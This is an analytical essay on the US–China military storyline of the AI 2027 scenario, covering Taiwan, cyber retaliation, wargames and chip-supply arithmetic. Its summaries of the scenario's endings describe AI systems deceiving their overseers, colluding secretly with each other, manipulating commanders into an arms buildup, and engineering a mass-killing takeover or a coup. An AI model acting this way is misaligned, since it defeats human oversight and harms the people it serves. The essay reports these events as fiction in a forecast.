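# Military escalation, Taiwan and cyber retaliation in AI 2027's US–China story

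## AI 2027's US–China story and the points where force enters it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which an American company builds superintelligent AI (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. China steals one of the American company's AI systems, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. The two governments move forces around Taiwan and plan for further escalation, but they never go to war. Judging whether that peace is believable requires knowing what each government does, when, and how far ahead or behind it is at the time.

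### The authors and the status of their forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar scenario in 2021 that held up fairly well. Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing his computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. The team started from the present and asked, period by period, what would happen next. They scrapped the result and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played crises in which participants decide for governments or companies) and on comments from more than 100 people.

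Readers have often taken the year in the title as a firmer prediction than it was. According to a November 2025 note in the web edition of *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) year at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. Much of the military story is therefore unaffected by objections to the date, because it depends more on the order of events and the size of the leads than on the calendar.

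AI 2027's forecasts also become less certain as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extend existing trends. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research, and the scenario says the resulting progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. The story from October 2027 onward depends on guesses about the strategy of machines more capable than people, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The first mention of an attack on Taiwan is the only point about the use of force that comes in the better-grounded period before 2027.

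AI 2027 does not recommend either of its two endings. Kokotajlo and his co-authors ask readers to write their own version from the point where they think the story first goes wrong, which could mean adding a war. They planned to give out thousands in prizes for the best alternatives.

### What the two sides are racing with

OpenBrain and DeepCent are invented names for the leading American and Chinese AI developers. Their race depends on compute, the stock of chips available for training and running AI. Taiwan matters to the plot mainly because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and in the scenario it still supplies more than 80% of America's in August 2027. The other valuable asset is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the weights of OpenBrain's second-generation system, Agent-2,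 fit in a file of about 2.5 terabytes.

From mid-2026, China responds to its chip shortage by concentrating most new chips in the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant where its best researchers will also live. AI 2027's *Summary* puts the CDZ's share of the world's AI compute at 10%. The full scenario implies about 6% in August 2027, when China as a whole has 10% of the world's AI compute and keeps 60% of that in the CDZ.

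AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 25, a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 25 weeks without AI help. The multiplier includes the time experiments take but excludes gains from adding more chips, which account for about half of AI progress today. It measures relative speed, so diminishing returns can still stop progress even when the multiplier is high.

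| Date | Compute | DeepCent's lag | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of the world total | About 6 months | OpenBrain 1.5x (early 2026) |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's; other US companies together have five times DeepCent's | Not stated | OpenBrain 3x (January) |
| August 2027 | All US companies 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%; China 10% | 2 months | OpenBrain 25x, DeepCent 10x |
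| October 2027 | No new figures | 2 months | OpenBrain about 50x (September) |
| November 2027, race ending | No new figures | 3 months | Not stated |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain 50%, five times DeepCent's | Roughly level | Not stated |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain keeps its large advantage | Close behind | OpenBrain 200x, DeepCent 150x |

The lag in months is misleading by itself, because DeepCent's lag shrinks by two thirds between mid-2026 and August 2027 while the amount of research it is missing grows. In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain, which is working at about 1.5 times normal speed, so DeepCent is missing roughly nine months of ordinary research. In August 2027 it is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25 over those two months, so the missing research is somewhere between 20 and 50 months. These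 estimates are simple arithmetic on AI 2027's figures and ignore diminishing returns.

### From the first talk of Taiwan to the theft of Agent-2

In AI 2027, force first comes up in mid-2026. China's leader, called the General Secretary, has long preferred factories to software, but he now commits fully to AI and begins to nationalize the country's AI research. China is working with smuggled chips, older chips, and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. To counter the West's advantage, some Party members discuss extreme measures, either a military blockade of Taiwan's sea and air traffic or a full invasion. AI 2027 raises both as questions and doesn't answer them.

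The story turns to espionage instead. Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. In 2026, China's leadership therefore has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. Theft offers a way around the chip shortage without a war, but AI 2027 never directly compares theft with war.

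China waits until February 2027 and then steals Agent-2. OpenBrain has just shown the system to American defense officials, who care most about its hacking ability. It is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is under way. In a footnote, AI 2027 gives an arms buildup around Taiwan as one possible crisis, so it evidently allows that the island could be tense for reasons unrelated to AI.

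The theft takes less than two hours. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers. A monitoring system flags the unusual traffic, the company tells the White House, and the President authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then 40% of China's AI compute is in the CDZ, which is air-gapped (cut off from every outside network) and divided internally into separate sections. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent's engineers hurry to get Agent-2 running.

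AI 2027 covers all this in a few sentences. It does not describe what the attacks did to the other 60% of China's compute, which lay outside the CDZ. It also does not describe any Chinese retaliation or what became of the forces around Taiwan. The next month's chapter is about advances in algorithms.

### Plans for strikes, August to October 2027

By August, OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 25, and the mood among informed American officials is as grim as it was in the worst part of the Cold War. They ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenseless against hacking. They still struggle to take superintelligence seriously.

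The US government tightens its controls on chip exports and gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3, partly to build goodwill for a possible conflict. It also prepares for threats to its lead. One plan would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to hand other American companies' data centers to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic (physical) attacks on Chinese data centers as a final option, but nobody orders a strike.

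Beijing discusses its options with more urgency because it has a tenth of the world's compute and the new export controls will probably widen the gap. The hawks want action against Taiwan because of TSMC. Even the doves propose a drastic step, another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating an American data center. China would also like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because Washington prefers to extend its lead. AI 2027 reports the hawks' advice but never explains why the General Secretary does not take it.

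In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. A joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government negotiates a last-minute treaty or sabotages the Chinese project, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. They think sabotage would probably require kinetic strikes, which fits the failure of hacking to seriously damage the CDZ in February. The committee votes 6–4, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other.

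### The race ending: an arms buildup and a deal between machines

If the committee votes to carry on, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. The General Secretary understands that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States bring about regime change in China, and his researchers have frightened him with evidence that AI systems may pursue their own goals. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. That month OpenBrain also gives Agent-5, the next system, more autonomy in several fields, after a presentation that promised defense research and untraceable cyberattacks on China.

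AI 2027 describes no Chinese military move at this point, even though China has asked for a way out and been refused, and its leader believes his government's survival is at stake.

In 2028, AI systems on both sides encourage an arms buildup. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is developing new missiles, drones and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and the Chinese systems make the same case about the United States in Beijing. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In a footnote, AI 2027 suggests weapons including undersea drones that would follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once. Such drones could leave a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the buildup is dangerous even if nobody intends a war.

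In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms buildup and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The agreement is a sham, because the American and Chinese systems have already made a deal with each other against the humans and design Consensus-1 to serve their own aims. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The countries stay at peace in this ending because the AI systems advising them chose a deal over a fight, so the ending is weak evidence of how two human governments would have behaved.

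### The slowdown ending: threats of war

The more hopeful ending comes much closer to a war between states. OpenBrain returns to a weaker but more transparent system, and by December 2027 the two sides' AIs are about equally capable. Meanwhile, the President has used the Defense Production Act to put half of the world's compute under OpenBrain's control. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so Chinese ingenuity can no longer make up for the missing chips, and Beijing fears that the United States will gain a lead it can never close. It wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if they don't. AI 2027 adds, almost in passing, "They were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". Diplomats discuss options including war, a pause and a shared international project, but the governments settle on none of them. The United States tightens export controls again.

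The cyberattacks have more effect here than they did in February 2027. In December both sides are trying to hack and sabotage each other. AI 2027 calls the result a deadlock, but estimates that American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25%. Much of the slowdown comes from precautions, such as testing a dataset many times in case someone has poisoned it. By February 2028 the slowdown is 40%. Hundreds of thousands of American AI agents are then looking for ways to disrupt the CDZ, and the most promising targets are its chip deliveries, its few human staff and its power supply. The only Chinese responses AI 2027 describes are hacking, stronger defenses and vague threats of war.

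That same month Safer-3, OpenBrain's current system, gives the President three options: hold back and let China overtake him, race until the United States is able to crush China, or make a deal. It warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", reasoning that China may not fight and that the two countries could probably reach a deal before any nuclear exchange. A leader accepts the risk of war more openly here than anywhere else in the scenario.

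The gamble pays off, again because of the AI systems. Both countries build robots for war through the spring, and a summit in June fails. In July DeepCent-2, the newest Chinese system, secretly offers to betray its government in exchange for a share of space's resources. The American system accepts and reports the bargain accurately to the White House, while Beijing hears only about an attractive peace treaty. Both sides then start replacing their chips with ones that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI. Around 2030, a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the AI systems on both sides had planned for years ends Communist Party rule. The General Secretary feared regime change in the other ending, and it happens in this one because his government trusted its own AI.

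### The three objections

AI 2027's *Summary* says that such a race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", and that a trailing country without a deal may choose to fight. Both of the scenario's endings nevertheless include a deal, and for China the second deal turns out to be a surrender. The objections concern how the story reaches a deal without a war first.

In AI 2027, China never blockades or invades Taiwan, though its officials discuss doing so in mid-2026 and discuss action against the island again in August 2027. In the slowdown ending, China is preparing to invade. TSMC keeps supplying the chips that widen the US lead over China.

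Critics also find that the American cyberattacks have too few consequences. The President orders sabotage of a nuclear-armed state's most important technical project, and the visible result is some movement of forces near Taiwan. The slowdown ending is partly better, because the attacks do real harm, but China still responds only with hacking and threats.

The last objection is about timing. Each government can see a decisive lead coming, large enough for its holder to overpower every rival, and each has plans that might prevent it. The Pentagon has been asked for a strike plan, and Chinese hawks have made a case for acting against Taiwan. Yet both governments wait while the gap grows and AI systems take over the job of advising them.

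## Why China considers a blockade or invasion of Taiwan and does not order one

Readers who find AI 2027 too peaceful usually point to Taiwan, the island near China that makes most of the US's AI chips. By August 2027, the scenario's Chinese leaders believe that small differences in AI today will become critical gaps in military capability later. These readers argue that a government that thinks it is losing a decisive race ought to act against Taiwan, and the scenario's hawks agree.

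Some readers ask why China doesn't invade. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) turns 100 in 2027, and analysts already considered that year dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI. These readers would expect Beijing to attack that spring, once it knew about Agent-3. Others think China would have reason to act well before then. They argue that if superintelligence is only a few years away, export controls have already left China too short of chips to catch up, so a Chinese government that believed AI 2027 should blockade Taiwan at once, which wouldn't require landing soldiers. Supporters of this argument admit two weaknesses: China's own chip industry may catch up if AI takes longer, and a blockade may escalate.

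Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it "decently likely" that Taiwan will be at least under blockade by August 2027, perhaps with an invasion to follow in October. He gives this view, speaking only for himself, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). Yet he isn't convinced that Chinese leaders feel they are falling behind. He expects them to be content as fast followers, with Xi Jinping thinking about keeping pace rather than about AI that improves itself. The blockade he has in mind therefore doesn't depend on Chinese leaders fearing AI. Even if Beijing would not take superintelligence seriously, that would not explain why the older dispute over Taiwan leads to no blockade or invasion in AI 2027.

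### The silicon shield

Taiwan's chip industry used to count as a reason for peace, because China needed the island's chips as much as everyone else did and a war would have cut them off. Writers call this protection the "silicon shield".

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that American export controls are reversing the protective effect of Taiwan's chip factories. The fewer advanced chips China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if the factories stop. Meanwhile, American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers that depend on those factories, so China stands to gain more and more from stopping them. This process goes further in AI 2027 than it has in reality, as Washington's new export controls in August 2027 strengthen the case Chinese hawks make that month for acting against Taiwan.

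Taiwan's chip industry still deters China from attacking to some extent, however. In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated that losing Taiwan's output would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62% and of less advanced ones by 31%. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo depend on processors that TSMC makes for other firms. In the scenario, even China's AI effort gets some of its computing power from smuggled Taiwanese chips, and a blockade would stop those along with the legal ones.

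Timing also matters, because an attack aimed at American AI does the most damage while the United States still depends on Taiwan for chips. TSMC began making 4-nanometer chips in Arizona in 2025 and has committed over $100 billion to expanding there, but it still has to send those chips back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable product. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

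China's military position, by contrast, gives it a reason to wait. It already has the world's largest navy, and Bloomberg Economics expects it to have a larger submarine fleet than the United States by 2030–2035, so an attack is more likely to succeed later. Waiting makes sense for a leader who expects AI to develop over decades, but not for AI 2027's General Secretary, because a larger submarine fleet in 2035 won't help him if the AI race ends in 2027.

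### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

An invasion could gain China the most, but it is also the riskiest option. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame of a Chinese landing 24 times. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but the three lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of servicemembers. China also lost heavily, and CSIS warned that failure might destabilize Communist Party rule.

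A quarantine is at the other end of the scale. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is an act of war under international law. Because China regards Taiwan as its own territory, it could describe almost any interference with shipping as domestic law enforcement. Swift suggested that China might cite violations of its laws on making or exporting chips, a pretext that would suit the hawks in AI 2027.

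CSIS studied a blockade separately from an invasion. *Lights Out?* (Cancian et al., 2025) uses 26 wargames to examine what would happen if China tried to stop merchant ships from reaching Taiwan in 2028. It treats a quarantine as the mildest form of blockade and gives each side four levels of force.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and maritime militia board and seize ships without opening fire | Taiwan uses force only in and close to its own waters |
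| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships in a declared exclusion zone | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that attack or try to board ships in the zone |
| 3 | Chinese forces openly attack merchant ships and their escorts in the zone | US forces join Taiwan and fight the PLA inside the zone |
| 4 | China attacks Taiwan itself, US forces and possibly Japan | US forces attack outside the zone, including on the Chinese mainland |

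In 21 of the games, the organizers fixed both sides' escalation levels in advance to see who had the advantage at each combination. In the other five, the players could escalate or back down as they liked. Each turn covered a week, and the games could run for 20 weeks. Models calculated which ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and economy. The players saw the results before making their decisions for the next week.

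In the mildest option, China used only its coast guard and other nonmilitary forces, which Taiwan's military could defeat. When China used submarines and mines, Taiwan could not cope alone. It lost 40% of inbound ships even with a maximum effort and American munitions. Food was never a problem, but natural gas ran out in about ten days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted twenty.

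None of the games was about AI, but their electricity figures matter for AI chip production. Closing the sea lanes could stop TSMC from making the chips, though finished ones are light and valuable enough to leave by air. The organizers calculated that if nothing got through, Taiwan's power output would fall to 20% of normal by about the ninth week, enough only for emergency services and too little for any chip factory to run normally. Larger stockpiles and other preparations would delay this, leaving the island with about 80% of its power in the eighth week.

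American intervention changes the result. In one game that CSIS described at the launch, China attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity supply fell to 35% of its peacetime level at the worst point, but the convoys had fully restored it by the end of the 20 weeks. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and both sides lost dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. In return for its losses, China would have interrupted chip production for only a few months. To stop production for longer, it would have had to defeat the convoys or bomb Taiwan's power grid, and bombing the grid belongs to the highest level of escalation.

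The games with no fixed levels come closest to testing AI 2027's peaceful outcome. The players were reluctant to escalate, but in most games they answered what they saw as escalation with small steps of their own. Two of the five games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Other teams found ways to avoid general war. Five games are too few to estimate the odds of war, and all began after China had decided on a blockade, so they can't show how likely that decision is. The organizers also excluded nuclear weapons, which probably makes the games look safer than a real crisis would be.

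Cancian and his co-authors also found that a blockade was a poor first step toward an invasion, because it puts other countries on alert and China can lose forces it would need for a landing. Harms's sequence of a blockade in August and an invasion in October is therefore less natural than it sounds. Beijing would do better to choose one at the start. Since an invasion is very dangerous and a blockade might not work, a divided leadership has good reason to put off the choice.

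### How well the reasons for restraint hold up

The most common explanation for China's restraint is that a war would ruin Taiwan's chip factories. Bloomberg Economics notes that many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its economic centers, so even accurate strikes might damage the factories. Cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could interrupt their utilities, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an alternative version of the story, China invades in late 2026 and mostly succeeds, but TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands.

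All of this makes it foolish to invade in order to capture TSMC, but it is a much weaker reason against attacking only to deprive the United States of chips. In August 2027 American companies have seven times China's computing power, and nearly all their new chips come through TSMC's factories in Taiwan. China could narrow that gap by stopping production, even if it captured no working machines, although the chips already in American data centers would keep running. A reply to the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks Kokotajlo's team to revise their compute forecast for this case. The risk to the factories therefore restrains a leader who hopes to use them, but AI 2027's hawks have little reason to expect that China could.

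The danger of American and Japanese intervention is a better reason not to attack. Bloomberg judges that China could probably overwhelm Taiwan's own defenses, but the United States could prevent a Chinese victory. Japan would be hard to keep out, because American forces would operate from bases there and the convoys would pass through Japanese waters. The General Secretary in AI 2027 has a great fear that an America with superintelligence will overthrow the Party, but a failed invasion could endanger the Party before any superintelligence exists.

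Beijing might reasonably see an opportunity, because Washington may not fight. Official US policy is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that Washington avoids saying whether it would defend Taiwan. Bloomberg sees little reason to think that President Trump has lost his personal skepticism about doing so. Harms, the MIRI researcher, expects him to back off, with the policy reduced to "a bunch of yelling and not much else".

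But the AI race also gives the United States a stronger reason to fight. The President in AI 2027 has made winning the race his main aim, and losing TSMC would jeopardize it. The Pentagon is already planning strikes on Chinese data centers, so China could not safely assume that the United States would stay out. US dependence on Taiwan tempts China to attack but also makes an American response more likely, so the scenario is more stable in this respect than its critics allow.

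Trade losses look prohibitive at first. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP, more than the Covid-19 pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis. China would lose 11% of its GDP, the United States 6.6%, Japan 14.7% and South Korea 23%. Bloomberg assumes a 40% loss for Taiwan, based on other modern wars.

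These figures combine the effects of a chip shortage, a collapse in trade, and panic in the financial markets. The war scenario assumes that US–China trade stops completely and American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. It also assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither power strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. The blockade scenario assumes 50% tariffs between the US and China and 25% tariffs between China and America's allies, but the output of advanced electronics such as smartphones still falls by 60%.

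These losses would deter a government that was weighing Taiwan against ordinary prosperity. They would do less to deter one that expected to lose power altogether if it lost the race, since a country can recover from an 11% fall in GDP. Bloomberg's model also leaves out a possible crash in American markets and investment, which depend heavily on optimism about AI. The economists warn that such a crash could push US losses above their estimate, and a collapse in American AI spending would be one of Beijing's main aims.

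China's leaders may also not believe the forecast. In the real world, this is probably their strongest reason not to order a blockade or invasion. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider it debatable whether Xi thinks human-level AI is near. China seems to be focusing on applying AI in fields such as robotics, and its researchers are also trying approaches other than large language models. Xi also has to worry about a fragile economy and an army with little combat experience and a series of corruption scandals. Taiwan remains mainly a political question for him, whatever happens in AI.

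In early 2026, Bloomberg's economists thought a war over Taiwan was probably not imminent, but that the risk was rising. Their tension index, which tracks Chinese military activity and official rhetoric, had risen markedly since President Lai Ching-te took office in Taiwan in 2024. It was still below its peak of August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island.

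In AI 2027, disbelief in an intelligence explosion explains China's restraint in 2026 much better than its restraint in 2027. In mid-2026 the best American AI speeds up research by about 50%, and few governments would start a war over that. By August 2027 the Chinese leadership accepts that an intelligence explosion is under way, so disbelief can no longer explain why it doesn't attack.

AI 2027 could instead explain China's inaction by timing. A 20-week blockade that began in mid-August 2027 would end in early January, and in the race ending superintelligence arrives in December. By the time China's leaders are convinced of the danger, cutting off new chips can no longer do much to prevent it. This is the best defense of their inaction, but a Chinese planner in August 2027 couldn't know that superintelligence would arrive so soon. At the slow end of AI 2027's own range, the last four months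 of the race would stretch into the spring of 2029, and a long interruption in chip supplies might decide the race.

### A quarantine as a bargaining tool

The hawks' case is stronger if the aim is to bargain. A quarantine would give Washington a reason to discuss the arms control treaty that China wants in August 2027. It would also be the easiest option to begin. China has held many blockade drills since 2022, and PLA doctrine includes a "joint blockade campaign". *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that frequent exercises could let China move quickly to a full blockade.

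An American response would take time to organize. At the CSIS launch, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities doubted that countries that only had to reroute their ships would see a blockade as an existential threat, so she expected the United States to struggle to build a coalition. Cancian and his co-authors suggest that direct military action could wait a week or two while diplomats assemble one. China could use that time to negotiate.

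A blockade would be hard for China to end. Peck (2025), in *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns*, reports some of the concessions that CSIS thinks might let China declare victory and withdraw. Taiwan could accept international observers in its customs houses, or repeat word for word the "1992 Consensus", an ambiguous formula about there being one China. Such gestures might settle a dispute about sovereignty, but they would not address China's worry about OpenBrain. For that, China would want access to chips or a verifiable limit on AI development, and Washington is offering neither.

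China also has a less dangerous way to apply pressure. In 2025 it answered American technology restrictions with export controls on rare earth metals and magnets, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick read this as a sign of its growing willingness to escalate. They add that this economic leverage may shrink with time. A cautious General Secretary would probably use it before sending the coast guard to stop ships, and he might never send the coast guard at all. But he would probably try something. AI 2027 makes a fairly good case against an invasion in August 2027 and a weaker one against a blockade. It does not explain why a leader who wants a treaty, and has just failed to get one by asking, does not use Taiwan to get it.

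## What losing Taiwan's chips would do to each side's computing power

If China blockaded Taiwan, American data centers would keep running on the chips they already have, and American companies would lose only the new chips they had expected to add. The damage would depend on how fast the stock of chips was growing and how long the interruption lasted. China would lose some chips too, because part of its supply comes from Taiwan.

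In AI 2027, the stock of AI chips grows so fast that new chips soon provide more computing power than old ones. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind the scenario's hardware figures, Dean (2025) measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. He expects the world to have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later, when about 60% of the world's AI compute would come from chips less than a year old.

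### A year without most of Taiwan's chips

Simple arithmetic with AI 2027's numbers gives a rough idea of what a blockade could achieve, though the calculation is not in AI 2027 itself. In August 2027 American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so the two sides start with 70 and 10 units. Dean's average growth rate for the whole world is 2.25x a year, and he expects China's share to stay roughly constant. If both sides grow at that rate, after a year of peace the United States has 157.5 units and China has 22.5.

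If a blockade stopped 80% of new American chips, roughly the share that TSMC makes in the scenario, American companies would add only 17.5 units over the year instead of the 87.5 they expected.

| Situation after one year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blockade | 157.5 | 22.5 | 7:1 |
| United States loses 80% of its new chips | 87.5 | 22.5 | 3.9:1 |
| Same, and China loses half of its new chips | 87.5 | 16.25 | 5.4:1 |
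| United States loses all its new chips, China none | 70 | 22.5 | 3.1:1 |

The blockade improves China's relative position only if China loses a smaller fraction of its new chips than the United States does. If American companies got no new chips and China lost none, China would still need almost two and a half years to catch up. If American companies lost 80% of their new chips, China would never catch up, because the remaining 20% would still exceed China's entire supply.

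These totals overstate the American advantage, because American companies compete with one another. OpenBrain has only 20 of the 70 American units in August 2027, while DeepCent has nearly all of China's 10. After a year without 80% of its new chips, OpenBrain would have 25 units to DeepCent's 22.5, almost erasing its lead. But the President already has a plan to give OpenBrain the other companies' data centers under the Defense Production Act. With those, OpenBrain would start the year with 50 units and end it with 62.5, nearly three times as many as DeepCent. A blockade would give him a strong reason to carry out that plan.

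### Why the starting date matters

AI 2027's race ending reaches superintelligence in December 2027, about four months after a blockade that starts in mid-August. American compute would normally grow by 31% in that time. If the blockade removed 80% of that growth, the United States would have about 19% less compute than expected. If the same cut started eighteen months before December 2027, it would have about 56% less.

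| Start of the cut | American shortfall in December 2027, at 2.25x growth a year | At 3x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 56% | 65% |
| December 2026 | 44% | 53% |
| August 2027 | 19% | 25% |

OpenBrain could probably cope with a 19% shortfall. Dean expects the leading company to spend 18% of its compute on serving customers in the third quarter of 2027 and 13% in the fourth, so it could make up most of the shortfall by turning customers away. A 56% shortfall would be too large to make up this way, and OpenBrain would have to run fewer experiments. In AI 2027, compute for experiments is already the bottleneck for its AI researchers.

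A blockade therefore helps China most if it comes early, when its leaders have the least evidence that they need one. By August 2027 the threat to the Party's survival is clear, but a blockade would help less because most of the chips that will determine the outcome of the race are already running.

The 2.25x growth rate is an average of Dean's yearly figures, which rise from about 2.1x in 2025 to 2.5x in 2027. At 2.5x, the August shortfall would be 21%. Compute has so far grown faster than he expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. The last column of the table uses that faster rate, which makes a blockade more harmful but doesn't change the pattern.

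Compute growth may also slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, puts today's rate at about 2.2x a year and expects it to fall to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the finest circuits are scarce. At 1.25x, a yearlong blockade would leave American compute only 16% below its expected level. If superintelligence takes until the 2030s, China would have more time for a blockade to work, but each year of blockade would do less to hold back American compute.

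All these figures leave out stockpiles and chips in transit. A chip that left Taiwan in July may not be running in a data center until autumn, and companies could also use up their stockpiles. If this delayed the effect of an August blockade by two months, the December shortfall would be about 10% instead of 19%. The figures also leave out old chips that wear out and any fall in American investment after a stock market crash. They are based on an immediate and complete cut, although Taiwan's factories would probably slow down over several weeks as the island ran short of power.

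### Krym's estimates for a destroyed Taiwan

A war that destroyed Taiwan's factories would interrupt production for much longer than a blockade. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, by StanislavKrym, who writes on the forum LessWrong, uses a short computer simulation to estimate the effects of an invasion in March or November 2026. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, and "aligned" means it has the goals its makers intended.) Both dates have passed without an invasion, but the simulation is still useful for testing how much the race depends on Taiwan.

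At the start, in May 2025, OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's compute. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4x a year and DeepCent's grows 5x. The invasion of Taiwan cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips to one-eighteenth, but Washington responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' data centers, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. DeepCent gets a similar boost in May 2026, when China pools its resources. In January 2027 China steals Agent-2, which gives DeepCent all the progress OpenBrain had made by then.

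Krym tried two assumptions about how compute turns into progress. In the first, progress depends on the square root of compute, so a company with four times the chips moves twice as fast. A March invasion then cuts the American lead to three months, and a November invasion cuts it to eight. In the second, progress is proportional to compute, which may be closer to the truth once AI systems do the research themselves. Under this assumption, DeepCent has done as much total computing as OpenBrain 37 months from the start if the invasion comes in March, and 41 months from the start if it comes in November. Krym dates the November case to December 2028, but 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028. If Washington does not merge the American companies, DeepCent catches up in 33 months even with a November invasion.

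Krym concludes from this that an invasion would probably rule out AI 2027's slowdown ending. In that ending, OpenBrain can go back to a safer system because it has spare compute, which it would not have after an invasion.

The conclusion rests on an assumption that heavily favors China. Krym writes that an invasion would leave both countries with only their domestic chips, but the code reduces only OpenBrain's supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing 5x a year, and it is hard to see where China would get so many chips. By October 2028, DeepCent can do about 4.4 × 10²⁸ operations a month, more than three times Dean's figure for the leading American company at the end of 2027, when TSMC is still working normally.

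DeepCent could not keep up that pace for long even in peacetime. Much of the growth that Dean expects in Chinese frontier AI comes from moving chips China already has onto the project. He expects frontier AI to take up 90% of China's compute by 2027, which leaves almost nothing more to move. If DeepCent's growth fell to 2.25x a year when the November invasion began, it would have done only about half as much computing as OpenBrain by October 2028, even after stealing Agent-2. Even that growth rate is generous for a country that has just lost its Taiwanese supply.

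Krym's simulation is more convincing about the United States. In it, the Americans do much worse if they lose Taiwan and leave their remaining chips divided among competing companies. The simpler arithmetic for OpenBrain also suggests this.

### What could replace Taiwan's production

The 80% loss in these examples assumes that American companies find few substitutes, the most obvious being chips from TSMC's factories in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was increasing its production of 4-nanometer chips and contributing to profits by July 2026. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and it had begun preparing the site for a fourth. The second factory could add some chips during AI 2027's final months. The third would be too late, because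 a factory needs time to start production after its equipment arrives.

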